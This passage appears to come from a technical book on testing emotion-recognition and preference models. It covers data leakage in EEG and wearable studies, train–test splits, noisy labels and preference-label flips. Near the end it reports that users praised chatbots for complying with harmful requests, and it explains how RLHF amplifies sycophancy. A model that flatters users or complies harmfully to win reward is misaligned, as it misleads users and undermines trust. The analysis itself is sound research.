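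The second test checks whether the model picks up information about a clip beyond its emotion. It uses made-up categories (pseudocategories). In FACED-2, the researchers sorted the clips into 12 groups, each containing one positive and one negative clip. Knowing a clip's emotion doesn't help a model guess its group, and the groups have no meaning that it could apply to a new clip, so it can do well only by recognising clips from training.

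They trained a classifier to predict the group and tested it on new people, first with familiar clips and then with new ones. The expected accuracy on new clips is 1 in 12. DAEST's accuracy was 24.5 percentage points higher on familiar clips than on new ones. Accuracy was higher on familiar clips in every case they tested, including MSHCL with nine emotions (by 21.6 points), where the probe had been inconclusive. On SEED, the gap was 38.8 points for CLISA and 46.6 for DAEST.

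A model can carry information that it doesn't use, so Xu and Plataniotis also measured how much accuracy depends on familiar clips. They held out a block of people and a block of clips together, a design they took from Bendrich and colleagues.

A joint hold-out leaves much of the data unused. With five blocks of people and five blocks of clips, each round trains on 64% of the recordings and tests on 4%. The remaining 32% pair a test person with a training clip or a training person with a test clip, so they can't go into either set. Accuracy might fall simply because the classifier has less to learn from. Xu and Plataniotis therefore compared its accuracy with that of a matched baseline classifier, which was trained on the same reduced set of clips and tested on the same new people, but with clips from the training set, so that the two would differ only in whether the test clips were familiar.

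### Correcting the drop for DAEST

On FACED-2, where guessing would score 50%, DAEST was right 81.76% of the time with familiar clips and 61.01% with new ones.

Even this comparison slightly understates the drop. Each system saves the version of its classifier that scores best on the test data, which inflates accuracy, especially when the test set is small. The joint hold-out has a smaller test set than the baseline, so the new-clip score is inflated more.

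To measure the bonus, Xu and Plataniotis repeated everything with shuffled training labels, giving all the pieces of one person's recording of one clip the same shuffled label. With nothing to learn, DAEST still scored 54.73% on familiar clips and 60.10% on new ones. The procedure by itself thus produced a "drop" of −5.37 points, and subtracting it gives

corrected drop = (81.76 − 61.01) − (54.73 − 60.10) = 20.75 + 5.37 = 26.12 points

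The table gives the same calculation for all three systems. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

| System | Familiar clips | New clips | Drop | Drop with shuffled labels | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.72% | 60.21% | 11.51 | −6.39 | 17.90 |
| MSHCL | 76.42% | 74.02% | 2.40 | −2.94 | 5.35 |
| DAEST | 81.76% | 61.01% | 20.75 | −5.37 | 26.12 |

The correction assumes that picking the best version helps as much with real labels as with shuffled ones. If it helps less with real labels, the true drop for DAEST is probably between 20.75 and 26.12 points.

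On new people and new clips, DAEST scored 61.0% with real labels and 60.1% with shuffled ones, and CLISA scored 60.2% and 61.7%. These results give little sign that either system learned anything about emotion that carries over to new clips. MSHCL probably did, since it scored 74.0% with real labels and 58.4% with shuffled ones. A team that compared the systems only on familiar clips would choose DAEST, even though it scored 13 points lower than MSHCL on new ones.

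Across all datasets, the corrected drop ranged from 2.17 points (MSHCL with nine emotions) to 44.43 points (DAEST with nine emotions). On SEED, it was about 12 points for both CLISA and DAEST. Xu and Plataniotis left MSHCL out of the SEED comparison because their reproduction reached only 48% accuracy, compared with the published 89%.

They describe these drops as a lower bound on the accuracy that comes from memorising clips, because they retrained only the classifiers without the held-out clips. The encoders had already trained on every clip, and the drops could be larger if the encoders were also retrained without the held-out ones.

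That argument is sound, but other effects could push in the opposite direction. In the nine-emotion version, each test fold contained only three emotions, and those three had lost training clips, so the classifier had fewer examples of the emotions it was tested on. This may account for part of the 44-point drop. A model might also learn a real response to slapstick and then fail on a clip of dry wit, which would lower its accuracy without any memorisation. The pseudocategory test makes memorisation the more likely explanation for much of the drop, but it can't show how much each of these two causes contributed. In either case, the model would be less accurate for users who watch new videos.

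### When the stimulus only hints at the label

A model can exploit the link between stimulus and label even when that link isn't fixed. In AMIGOS, three annotators rated each viewer's facial expressions every 20 seconds, so two viewers could get different labels for the same scene. But 97% of the samples from *The Dark Knight* were low in valence, compared with about 21% for *Mr. Bean*, so a model that recognises the film can do well without detecting anything about the viewer.

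Bendrich and colleagues tested one network on new films with familiar people and on new films with new people. Its F1 score for valence was 0.612 with familiar people and 0.639 with new people, and for arousal the scores were 0.603 and 0.682. The network did no worse with new people, at least in this small comparison. The data include only four long films, and the annotators agreed on 75% of the valence labels and 61% of the arousal labels, so small differences in these scores mean little.

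Recognising the song can be useful in a recommender, because if most people like a song, it is sensible to predict that the next listener will too. But the app already has each song's title and popularity, so if a camera model does no better than a baseline without video, the video is not improving the predictions.

Another inexpensive check is to use a signal from before the song begins. If the listener's face in the previous ten seconds predicts her rating as well as her face during the song does, the model isn't measuring her reaction to the song. (This works only if she doesn't know what is coming next.)

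### What FEEL found across 19 datasets

*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 model architectures on 19 public datasets of skin conductance and pulse, which a smartwatch or wristband can record. One task was to sort recordings into four categories: pleasant or unpleasant, each with high or low arousal. The F1 scores ranged from 0.987 on the WESAD dataset to 0.269 on ADARP.

In WESAD, 15 people read neutral text, watched funny clips, took a standard stress test and meditated, and the label came from the task. For most models, Singh and colleagues held out one person at a time for testing. For the pretrained models, they trained on half of the participants and tested on the other half. Recognising individuals therefore can't explain the score of 0.987. But every new person did the same tasks, which differ in more than emotion. For example, people talk to a panel during the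 stress test but are silent while meditating. The score is good evidence that a wristband can distinguish a few very different situations in a new person, but much weaker evidence that it can distinguish emotions in people who are all doing the same thing, such as listening to music.

ADARP comes from 11 people with alcohol use disorders who reported their feelings during daily life over two weeks. The score of 0.269 is close to what guessing would give with four equally common categories. Singh and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the uneven distribution of reports across the four categories. The score suggests that ADARP is a poor basis for a four-way classifier, but not that emotions in daily life are unreadable. On Dapper, a daily-life dataset of 88 people, the best model reached an F1 of 0.94 on the easier question of whether a feeling was pleasant or unpleasant.

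Singh and colleagues also trained models on one group of datasets and tested them on another. This is a harder test than subject hold-out, because the people, the situations and sometimes the sensors are all new. Some of the results look encouraging:

- Models trained on real-life data reached 0.79 on laboratory data and 0.78 on semi-realistic tasks such as job interviews.
- Models trained on laboratory devices reached 0.81 on a custom wristband.
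- Models trained on labels that came from the stimulus reached only 0.63 on people's own reports.

Each of these scores is the highest among several models. Only one of the 19 datasets, Dapper, used a custom wristband, so the 0.81 describes transfer to a single dataset. F1 can also be high because one answer is very common in the test data. Models trained on real-life data reached at most 0.49 on other real-life datasets, well below their best score on laboratory data. Models that had learned a general sign of emotion would probably not do so much worse on data similar to their own, so the scores may depend more on how easy the test dataset is than on what the model learned.

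The figures near 0.8 therefore support the modest claim that some patterns in skin conductance and pulse carry over to new people and equipment. The 0.63 is the most relevant result for an app meant to infer what a listener thinks. Even in its best case, a model trained on what a situation should make people feel was a mediocre predictor of what they said they felt.

### Checking EEG studies of what consumers like

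Companies would like to use brain recordings to predict what people will buy. *EEG-Based Consumer Behavior Prediction* (Afshar and Azimi, 2025) lists earlier prediction studies whose best accuracies ranged from 72% to 97%. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how each study split its data.

*DeePay* (Hakim, Golan and colleagues, 2023), the largest study in their list, measured preference carefully. People looked at pictures of 72 products while eight electrodes recorded their brain activity, then stated how much they would pay for each. At the end, the researchers picked one trial at random and carried out the purchase if the bid was higher than a random price, so people had a reason to bid honestly. After exclusions, 183 people remained. A network distinguished high from low bids with 75.09% accuracy, compared with 51.82% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

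The researchers got that 75% by splitting all trials at random, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Each person saw each product three times. For any test trial, the chance that at least one of the other two viewings was in the training set was 1 − 0.2², or 96%, before the researchers removed middling bids from training. People also bid consistently, with a correlation of at least 0.74 between the second and third rounds of bids among those who stayed in the study. A network could therefore score well by recognising a person, a product, or one person's response to one product.

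Hakim and colleagues argue that 72 products are too many for the network to learn a separate signature for each, and they examined how much bids for the same product varied between people. This is a reasonable argument about products, particularly with only eight electrodes, but it doesn't address differences between people. Some people bid more than others, and Wang and colleagues' network could distinguish 50 people almost perfectly, so a network might predict bids by recognizing the bidder. The shuffled-label test doesn't rule this out, because shuffling individual labels also destroys any link between a person and her usual bid. A better test would shuffle each person's training labels among the products she saw. If the network still beat chance on the real test labels, it would be using her identity.

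Hakim and colleagues also designed stricter tests that held out single people, groups of 20 people, groups of 12 products, or whole product categories. The strictest held out 20 people and one category together. A company that wants to predict how a new customer will react to a new product should judge the method by that test, not by the 75%.

Two studies of the NeuMa dataset show how much the evaluation method can matter. For the dataset, 42 people browsed a digital supermarket brochure with 144 products and clicked on the ones they wanted to buy, about 18 each. *Multimodal consumer choice prediction using EEG signals and eye tracking* (Usman, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) reported 84.01% accuracy from brain recordings and eye movements together, and 74% from brain recordings alone.

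The researchers cut the recordings into one-second windows, each sharing half its data with the window before it and half with the window after, then used shuffled tenfold cross-validation. If the folds are random, there is a 99% chance that at least one of a test window's neighbours is in training. They describe no rule for keeping the people or products in the test set out of training. They also created artificial examples of the rarer answer, "buy", by blending similar real examples. If they did this before splitting the data, as the order of their description suggests, some training examples would be partly made from test examples.

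Afshar and Azimi used the brain recordings from the same dataset but made one example from each person's viewing of each product, so there were no overlapping windows. They used fivefold cross-validation and fitted their scaling and feature selection on the training data only. They too don't mention grouping by person or product. Several of their models were about 79% accurate, which is about the same as always answering "not buy". The most accurate model found only 2% of the purchases.

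A plain logistic regression was more useful. It found 51% of the purchases and gave a false alarm for 32% of the other products, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which is almost the same as the invented ratio for the listener's faint smile. Of the products it predicted would be bought, 29% were, compared with 21% of all products. Averaging its accuracy on purchases and on other products gives about 60%, well below the 74% that Usman and colleagues reported from brain recordings on artificially balanced data. Better features could explain some of the difference, but overlapping windows are a more likely reason for much of it. The 60% may also be too high, because the same people and products could appear in both the training and test data.

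*A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures* (Byrne, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2022) covered 174 papers. The most consistent signals were frontal alpha asymmetry, which is a difference in slow rhythms between the left and right front of the brain, and a later response called the late positive potential. Even these had mixed results when researchers related them to preference and purchases. A network that combines many signals may do better than any one of them, but 97% accuracy would be surprising if the best-known signals are this unreliable.

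*Frontal alpha asymmetry and instructed satisfaction-rating changes after price presentation* (Limmeechokchai, Chaisuwan and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of a check on timing. Participants rated a product, saw its price and then rated it again, under instructions to change the rating. In the first half of the experiment, frontal alpha asymmetry after the price appeared had some association with the change in rating. But the researchers found an association of similar or greater size in the seconds before the price appeared, when participants could not have been reacting to it. They concluded that their data don't support attributing the association to the price. Predicting the direction of single rating changes gave an AUC of 0.538, with an interval from 0.476 to 0.564. Leakage between training and test data would normally raise the AUC, and this one is already close to the chance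 level of 0.5, so a stricter split would probably not lower it much.

### Choosing a split

The right split depends on how the team will use the model. If the app will recommend new songs to existing users, the team can train on those users' data but should test on songs that are not in the training data. If the app will play a fixed catalogue to new users, the team should test on people who are not in the training data. If the app will recommend new songs to new users, the team needs the joint hold-out, which keeps both the test users and the test songs out of training. The table assumes that the team also chooses the model and its settings without looking at the test data.

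| Split | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random short windows | Memorising the exact windows used in training | Recognising the recording, the listener or the song |
| Whole plays held out | Matching one part of a play to another part of it | Recognising the listener or the song from other plays |
| People held out | Recognising individual listeners | Recognising the song; relying on traits that groups of people share, such as age |
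| Songs held out | Recognising individual songs | Recognising the listener; relying on features of a type of song, such as a dance beat |
| People and songs held out together | Recognising individual listeners or songs | Group traits, types of song, and circumstances such as having friends in the room |
| A separate dataset | Quirks of one group of people, one set of songs or one camera, if all of these differ | Causes that both datasets share; whether the label measures liking at all |

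## Training on reactions that are noisy and differ between people

If testing shows that a model relies on noise or on the wrong feature, the kitchen team has to change how it trains the model. It can change the labels, the way it combines listeners' data, the penalty for wrong predictions, or the data it collects. Each option removes some errors but not others, and several can do harm when their assumptions fail.

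### Ranking each person's reactions

Suppose Ana rates two songs 5 and 4 out of 5, and Ben rates the same songs 3 and 2. They agree on which song is better. But if a team counts 4 and above as a like, both of Ana's ratings become likes and both of Ben's become dislikes, so a model can predict these labels well by learning to tell Ana from Ben. If the team ranks each person's songs instead, Ana and Ben produce the same label.

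Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, a habit or mood that adds the same amount to both has no effect. This applies to smiles as well as ratings. Pairs from the same evening are the safest because the listener's mood is more likely to be the same for both songs, but they can still mislead if friends arrived between songs.

Martínez, Yannakakis and Hallam (2014), in *Don't Classify Ratings of Affect; Rank them!*, compared training on classes with training on rankings. They first generated 200 items from a known scoring rule, divided them among 20 simulated raters and shifted each rater's scores by a random amount. They then trained small neural networks on these ratings, either split into two classes or converted into ranked pairs of items from the same rater. Most ranking models reached a Kendall's tau of up to 0.9 on new items. The classifiers exceeded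 0.8 only when the split was near the middle of the scale.

The results from real people were weaker. Thirty-six people played eight rounds of a maze game while a device recorded their pulse and skin conductance. After each round, they rated seven feelings. Ranking models reached a tau above 0.3 for fun and frustration, and a smaller but significant correlation for excitement. Classifiers had significant results only for frustration and for one version of the fun labels. Both methods did poorly on the other four feelings, and neither could predict arousal or valence from a separate set of speech recordings.

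The ranking models compared people only with themselves, while the classifiers applied one threshold to everybody, so the ranking models' advantage may come from the within-person comparison rather than from ranking. Predicting how far each rating is from that person's average would help separate the two effects. Martínez and colleagues left out such numerical predictions because the step from 4 to 5 on a rating scale may not equal the step from 6 to 7.

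A later comparison supports ranking less strongly than its conclusion suggests. In *A Study on Affect Model Validity*, Melhart, Sfikas and colleagues (2018) compared ranking models with classifiers at predicting arousal from heart rate and skin conductance in DEAP and AMIGOS. On DEAP, the ranking models had an average tau of 0.17 to 0.19 and the classifiers 0.14 to 0.15. On AMIGOS, the ranking models had 0.10 to 0.13 and the classifiers 0.13 to 0.15. Melhart and colleagues conclude that ranking consistently does better, but each of these figures comes from a single reserved participant. For someone with 16 ratings, as in AMIGOS, chance gives tau a standard deviation of about 0.19. Their tests on the other participants favour ranking more clearly, since the ranking models ordered about 66–74% of pairs correctly while the classifiers barely beat always giving the most common answer. However,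 they used those same test results to choose a model setting.

Ranking also discards how much a listener likes the songs overall. Someone who hates both songs in a pair can produce the same label as someone who loves both, so a ranking model can order a playlist but can't predict whether the listener will like anything on it. Ranking can also increase the influence of the heaviest users, because someone with 20 plays provides 190 possible pairs and someone with 200 provides 19,900. The team can prevent this by giving each person the same total weight, or reduce it by pairing only consecutive plays. Consecutive pairs also guard against a rating scale that drifts over time, but they leave less data, and in the simulation they produced the least accurate ranking models.

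### Combining a listener's data with the group's

Making labels comparable doesn't settle how far to trust one listener's data. In the earlier example, upbeat songs drew 70% of smiles from the expressive tenth of users and 30% from the reserved majority, or 34% for the average user. Partial pooling estimates each user's true share by combining her data with that average:

estimate = w × own share + (1 − w) × group average

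w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of smiles, σ² is the variance of a single smile around the user's true share, and τ² is the variance of true shares between users. In the example, σ² is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both types of user, and τ² is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.0144, so σ²/τ² is about 14.6.

One user has 3 smiles, all at upbeat songs. The weight on her own rate is 3 / 17.6, or 0.17, so the estimate is 0.17 × 100% + 0.83 × 34%, or about 45%. Another user has 300 smiles, 210 of them at upbeat songs. Her weight is 300 / 314.6, or 0.95, so the estimate is about 68%, close to her own 70%.

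The table gives the typical error of each approach, in percentage points, if the smiles are independent.

| Smiles | Weight on own data | Error using own data only | Error using group average only | Error using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| 15 | 51% | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 300 | 95% | 3 | 12 | 3 |

Partial pooling helps most for listeners with a moderate amount of data. With 3 smiles, it is hardly better than using the group average, and with 300 it is hardly better than using the listener's own data. The team also doesn't have to choose a cut-off at which it starts to trust someone's data. The disadvantage is that estimates for people with unusual tastes stay too close to the group average until enough of their own data has been collected. In this example, a listener needs about 15 smiles before her own data count for more than the group's.

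The formula also assumes that how often people smile is unrelated to what they like, which is false here. If the first user is new, 45% is a reasonable estimate. If she has used the app for months and smiled only three times, she is almost certainly a reserved user, and the right figure is near 30%. The team should then pool her data with data from other people who rarely smile.

Partial pooling gives too much weight to a user's own data if it treats correlated smiles as independent. If the 300 smiles came from 30 evenings with ten smiles each, and the correlation within each evening was 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 55 independent smiles, and the weight on the user's own data should fall from 95% to 79%. Partial pooling also can't remove an error that everyone shares. If friends make all listeners smile more at dance songs, the group average is wrong in the same direction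 as each person's data.

### Discounting clicks that do not reflect liking

People click on headlines and leave after a few seconds, or buy books they end up disliking. Recommender researchers call these clicks and purchases false positives. In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) measured how much false positives harm recommendations. They counted a news click as false if the reader stayed for less than 10 seconds, and a book purchase as false if the buyer rated the book below 3 out of 5. Including the false positives in training lowered one neural recommender's recall by 24% for news and 10% for books. Recall here is the share of the items a user liked that appear near the top of their recommendations.

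Early in training, the false positives had larger penalties than the genuine positives because they didn't fit what the network was learning about people's tastes. By the end, the network had memorised the false positives and the difference had almost disappeared. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two ways to reduce the influence of positives with large penalties during training.

The truncated loss ignores the positives with the largest penalties. At training step T, the share it discards is

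min(α × T, ε_max)

so it starts at zero and rises steadily to a ceiling. The reweighted loss keeps every example but multiplies its penalty by p^β, where p is the model's current probability for the recorded reaction. With β = 0.2, a click that the model considered 90% likely keeps 98% of its penalty, and one that it considered 10% likely keeps 63%.

They tested truncation and reweighting on three recommenders and three datasets, the third being restaurant reviews. Truncation improved the accuracy measures by an average of 5% to 13%, depending on the recommender, and reweighting by 2% to 14%. Yet truncation was not good at picking out false positives. On the book data, it discarded nearly half of them, but only about 10% of the purchases it discarded were false positives, about twice the share expected from discarding at random.

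The method also assumes that false positives are a minority, which is doubtful for smiles. In the earlier example, 73% of the listener's smiles came during songs she didn't like. Even among news clicks, 59% were false, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is one reason the news data showed the smallest gains. False positives with a regular cause are a bigger problem. If the listener always smiles at dance songs when friends are over, those smiles are easy to predict, so they have small penalties and the method keeps them.

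A small number of ratings can help. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* by training on explicit feedback before or after the denoising stage, and reported further improvements. The kitchen app could collect such feedback by occasionally asking the listener whether she liked a song.

### Why denoising can penalise rare items

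A large penalty can also mean that the model hasn't had enough data to learn about an item. In *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026) prove that if weights fall as penalties rise, and unpopular items tend to have larger penalties, denoising increases the total weight of positive reactions to popular items relative to the total for unpopular ones. This doesn't have to happen in every dataset, but in restaurant data they found that genuine likes for unpopular places could have larger penalties than false ones.

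Suppose the listener genuinely likes both a hit and an obscure song, and the model gives her reactions to them probabilities of 80% and 10%. With β = 0.2, the reweighted loss gives the hit a weight of 0.96 and the obscure song 0.63. Zeng and colleagues correct this by making the denoising weaker for unpopular items:

new weight = (1 − s) + s × old weight

Here s is the square root of the ratio of the item's popularity to that of the most popular item. If the hit is the most popular song, s is 1 and its weight stays at 0.96. If the obscure song is 1% as popular, s is 0.1 and its weight rises from 0.63 to 0.96, so the two likes count equally.

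The table shows the percentage of liked items that appeared among each user's top 50 recommendations. GMF is a fairly simple recommender. LightGCN also uses indirect connections, such as the tastes of people who liked the same items.

| Recommender and data | No denoising | Truncated | Reweighted | Popularity-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF, books | 12.22 | 12.94 | 12.31 | 13.69 |
| GMF, restaurants | 8.57 | 8.85 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
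| LightGCN, books | 17.66 | 13.51 | 13.94 | 17.49 |
| LightGCN, restaurants | 12.15 | 9.89 | 9.32 | 11.40 |

The popularity-aware version was best for GMF, but with LightGCN, training without denoising did best, and both 2020 methods lowered recall by about a fifth to a quarter. LightGCN without denoising also beat every version of GMF, so the choice of recommender mattered more than the choice of loss. Zeng and colleagues suggest that LightGCN already smooths out noise through its indirect connections. They report single results without tests across repeated training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance, though the large drops for LightGCN are less likely to be.

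The kitchen team would be safest including a version without denoising in every comparison and checking recall for obscure songs separately. It also needs some explicit ratings for the test because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, reaction logs alone aren't enough to determine how likely a recorded reaction is to reflect real liking.

### Allowing for flipped preferences

Comparisons can go wrong too, as when the listener prefers song A but smiles more at song B. The label is then flipped. Let p be the model's probability that she prefers the recorded winner. If every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, then, as with the unreliable test labels earlier,

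P(recorded winner) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Training on this probability limits the damage from any one label. If the recorded winner's score is 4 lower than the loser's, p is 1.8% and the ordinary penalty is about 4.0. With ε = 20%, the probability of the recorded result rises to 21% and the penalty falls to about 1.6.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies a related correction to direct preference optimization (DPO). It adjusts the penalty so that its average over random label flips equals the penalty on correct labels. The resulting models won more comparisons than models trained with ordinary DPO or with a simpler method that softens every label.

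If every comparison has the same probability ε of being recorded backwards, and ε is below 50%, the option that people prefer more often will still win more of the recorded comparisons, though by a smaller margin. Errors that depend on the content can reverse the result, and correcting for the average error rate can then make the result worse.

Suppose listeners prefer a ballad to a comic song 60% of the time. The comic song makes people smile whether or not they want to hear it again, so the label flips in 40% of the cases where they prefer the ballad and only 10% of the cases where they prefer the comic song. The ballad therefore wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of the recorded comparisons. The average flip rate is 28%. If the team knew this rate and corrected for it, it would calculate

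(0.40 − 0.28) / (1 − 2 × 0.28) ≈ 27%

The true figure is 60%, so the correction has moved the estimate further from the truth.

Differences between users cause a similar problem. Suppose one listener's smiles identify the right winner 95% of the time, and another's only 50% because she smiles at everything out of politeness. A model that uses a single flip rate for both will give too little weight to the first listener's smiles and too much to the second's.

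Newer methods let the error rate vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability from the content and how the two answers relate to each other. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows a different error rate in each direction, as the ballad example requires, and lets both rates vary between examples. But if the comic song wins 60% of comparisons in a dataset, that could mean either that people prefer it or that labelling errors favour it. Telling the two apart requires assumptions beyond the labels.

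The kind of noise a method has been tested on therefore matters. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports good results with simulated mistakes that are more common when two options are close, and describes this as more realistic than uniform noise. It probably is, but the Bradley–Terry model already predicts inconsistent results for close comparisons. Good performance on such mistakes is little evidence that a method could handle the comic song.

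In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give each comparison its own reliability, w, instead of a shared 1 − ε. Training uses the label as given when w is 1, ignores it when w is 0.5, and reverses it when w is 0. A penalty on low reliabilities keeps w at 1 unless the model's predictions strongly contradict the label. When they fine-tuned a language model with 10–30% of the labels flipped, its win rate didn't fall as that share rose.

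They also prove a limit on what any such method can do. Suppose a flipped label and a correct one are equally likely beforehand, and the method even knows the true difference d between the two scores. The lowest possible error rate in deciding from one label whether it was flipped is

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

This is 50% when the listener is indifferent, 27% when d is 1 and 12% when d is 2. Errors are therefore hardest to find when preferences are faint. Finding every flipped label in a set of 10,000 would require differences of about 9 or more, meaning near-certain preferences.

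The method can handle label flips that depend on the content, but its guarantee requires the first fit to point in roughly the right direction. In the ballad example, the first fit would point the wrong way, so the method could rely on the wrong labels and reverse the right ones. Reweighting the smiles cannot reliably reveal this problem, but asking listeners directly about a sample of such pairs would.

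### Changing one feature at a time

When a feature such as a dance beat accompanies what the listener likes, the team can collect data that separate the two. Suppose a song's score depends on its tune and its beat:

r(A) − r(B) = a × (difference in tune) + b × (difference in beat)

If the songs with better tunes also have stronger beats, many combinations of a and b fit the data. A matched counterfactual pair changes one feature and keeps the other fixed. If two different tunes are played over the same beat, the second term is zero, so the listener's choice depends only on a. Likewise, the choice depends only on b if the same tune is played over two different beats. The colour swaps and ties in the 2026 experiments described earlier use the same principle.

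Matched pairs are easier to make with cubes or hotels than with songs. A new beat can change how a tune sounds, and the listener may really like dance beats, in which case removing their influence would be a mistake. The team should ask her which version she prefers instead of assuming she likes them equally. It also has to know which feature to vary, so matched pairs don't protect against a cause that nobody has thought of.

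Choosing songs at random can remove the effect of some unknown causes. In the earlier example, the listener smiled more at song B only because she more often had company when it played. If the app chose between songs A and B at random each time, she would have company equally often for both in the long run, and the gap in smile rates would disappear, even if the app never learned who was in the room. However, the app would sometimes have to play a song it would not otherwise have chosen, and she could spoil the comparison by skipping it.

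The team can also choose its questions carefully. Chen and colleagues pick the items whose ranking would most reduce the model's uncertainty, and use a series of comparisons to place each one in a single ranked list. They then derive a preference between the new item and every other item in the list. In a task where an agent had to cross a gap in a row of lava, the average return rose from 8.7 with standard training to 17.7 with their method, mainly because fewer of the five runs learned the wrong goal. Two other methods of choosing questions, which considered one pair at a time, were often statistically indistinguishable from standard training.

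Ranked lists are efficient but sensitive to errors. Placing a song in a list of 100 takes about seven comparisons if each one halves the remaining range. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all seven will be right only 48% of the time. One early mistake can put the song in the wrong half of the list and create dozens of false preferences. Ranked lists are therefore better suited to a few deliberate answers than to noisy reactions such as smiles. Chen and colleagues kept noise low in their experiments and acknowledge that their method may be sensitive to it.

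### Learning from what people say next

Chatbot users often praise, complain about or correct an answer in their next message. These reactions contain more information than a smile, but researchers disagree about how useful they are for training.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that praise was an unreliable sign of a good answer. They studied two collections of conversations, LMSYS, which comes from a site where people compare models, and WildChat, which comes from people who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users sometimes praised the chatbot for complying with a harmful request. Those requests were also of lower quality than average in LMSYS but of higher quality in WildChat. Praise can therefore be better evidence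 of a good answer in one group of users than in another.

Liu and colleagues then focused on answers that users had complained about or corrected. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite these answers, once using only the original request and once using the user's follow-up message too. They trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set of rewrites. The table shows the models' scores on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. The scales differ, but higher is better on both.

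| Model and conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with follow-up | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the follow-up messages helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: WildBench requests are already clear, and training on follow-ups teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes when it should follow the instructions. Errors in identifying feedback may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find it, and in their fully annotated conversations, about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback according to human annotators.

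Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They inserted errors into good answers and had a larger and a smaller model revise the answers with and without simulated user feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. With feedback from real conversations, the share rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

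They then took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong language model to judge which revision was better. For the larger model's revisions, the judge chose the fixed answer 55% of the time when the errors had been inserted and 34% of the time in real conversations. Across the wider set of revisions, feedback led to more substantive changes, and they argue that the judge is biased towards stylistic ones.

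The result for inserted errors is convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The result for real conversations is weaker because the language model that decided whether each revision had fixed the problem had low agreement with a human annotator there (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for inserted errors). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore come from wrong labels for which answer was fixed. "Can not detect" in the title is also too strong, since the judge chose correctly 81% of the time when it compared the smaller model's revisions of answers that had inserted errors.

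The two sets of measurements are compatible. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback helps a model correct the answer that the user complained about. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on such corrections improves answers to other people's questions. Both found that automatic judges often prefer answers written without the feedback, but they disagree about why. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training too, but they didn't train a model on the feedback.

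Biased judging could explain part of the drop on WildBench, where GPT-4 did the scoring. But GPT-4 also scored MT-Bench, so the bias would have to be worse on WildBench's harder questions. This is possible because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model is a poorer judge of errors it can't fix without help. To test this, researchers could train models with and without the follow-ups and score them on questions whose answers can be checked independently.

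The studies also differ in which feedback they used. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only feedback that should apply to every user with the same question, which was 48% of what they found. They left out feedback such as a user's later request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Liu and colleagues describe no such filter, so their models may have learned some users' personal preferences as general rules. A music recommendation app needs the feedback that this filter removes, but it should store that feedback as information about the individual listener and not use it to change other people's recommendations.

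Emotional reactions are also less specific than most of this feedback. The larger model succeeded 96% of the time when the simulated feedback included how to fix the error, 90% when it indicated only that something was wrong, and 86% with no feedback. A frown indicates at most that something is wrong, and it may not be about the song.

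## When emotional reactions become the training target of a product

Misreading smiles does more damage when a kitchen app composes music to produce them than when it only chooses between existing songs. Facebook (now Meta) and OpenAI have both optimised products partly for users' emotional reactions, and the results are unusually well documented.

### How optimisation enlarges a small error

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on a reward changes the share of outputs that have an unwanted trait. The trait they study is sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait. They start from the standard training objective, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the original model. Its ideal solution is

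new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β sets how hard training pursues the reward. Suppose 1% of the songs the app composes have comic lyrics, and the reward model gives comic lyrics 1 extra point whatever the rest of the song is like. Training then multiplies the odds of comic lyrics by e^β.

| β | Share of songs with comic lyrics |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1% |
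| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 60% |

The reward model makes the same one-point error in every row.

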